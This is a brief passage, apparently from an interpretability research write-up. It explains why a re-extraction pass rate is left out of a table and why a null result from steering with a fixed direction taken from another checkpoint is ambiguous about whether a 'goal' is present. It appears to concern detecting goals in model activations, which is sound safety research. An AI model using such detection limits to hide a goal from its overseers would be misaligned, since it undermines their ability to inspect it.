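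The pass rate is not in the table because it does not measure strength. It shows at which checkpoints re-extraction is possible. Where it is too low, the only way to steer is with a fixed direction from another checkpoint, and a null result could mean either that the goal is absent or that its direction differs from the fixed one.
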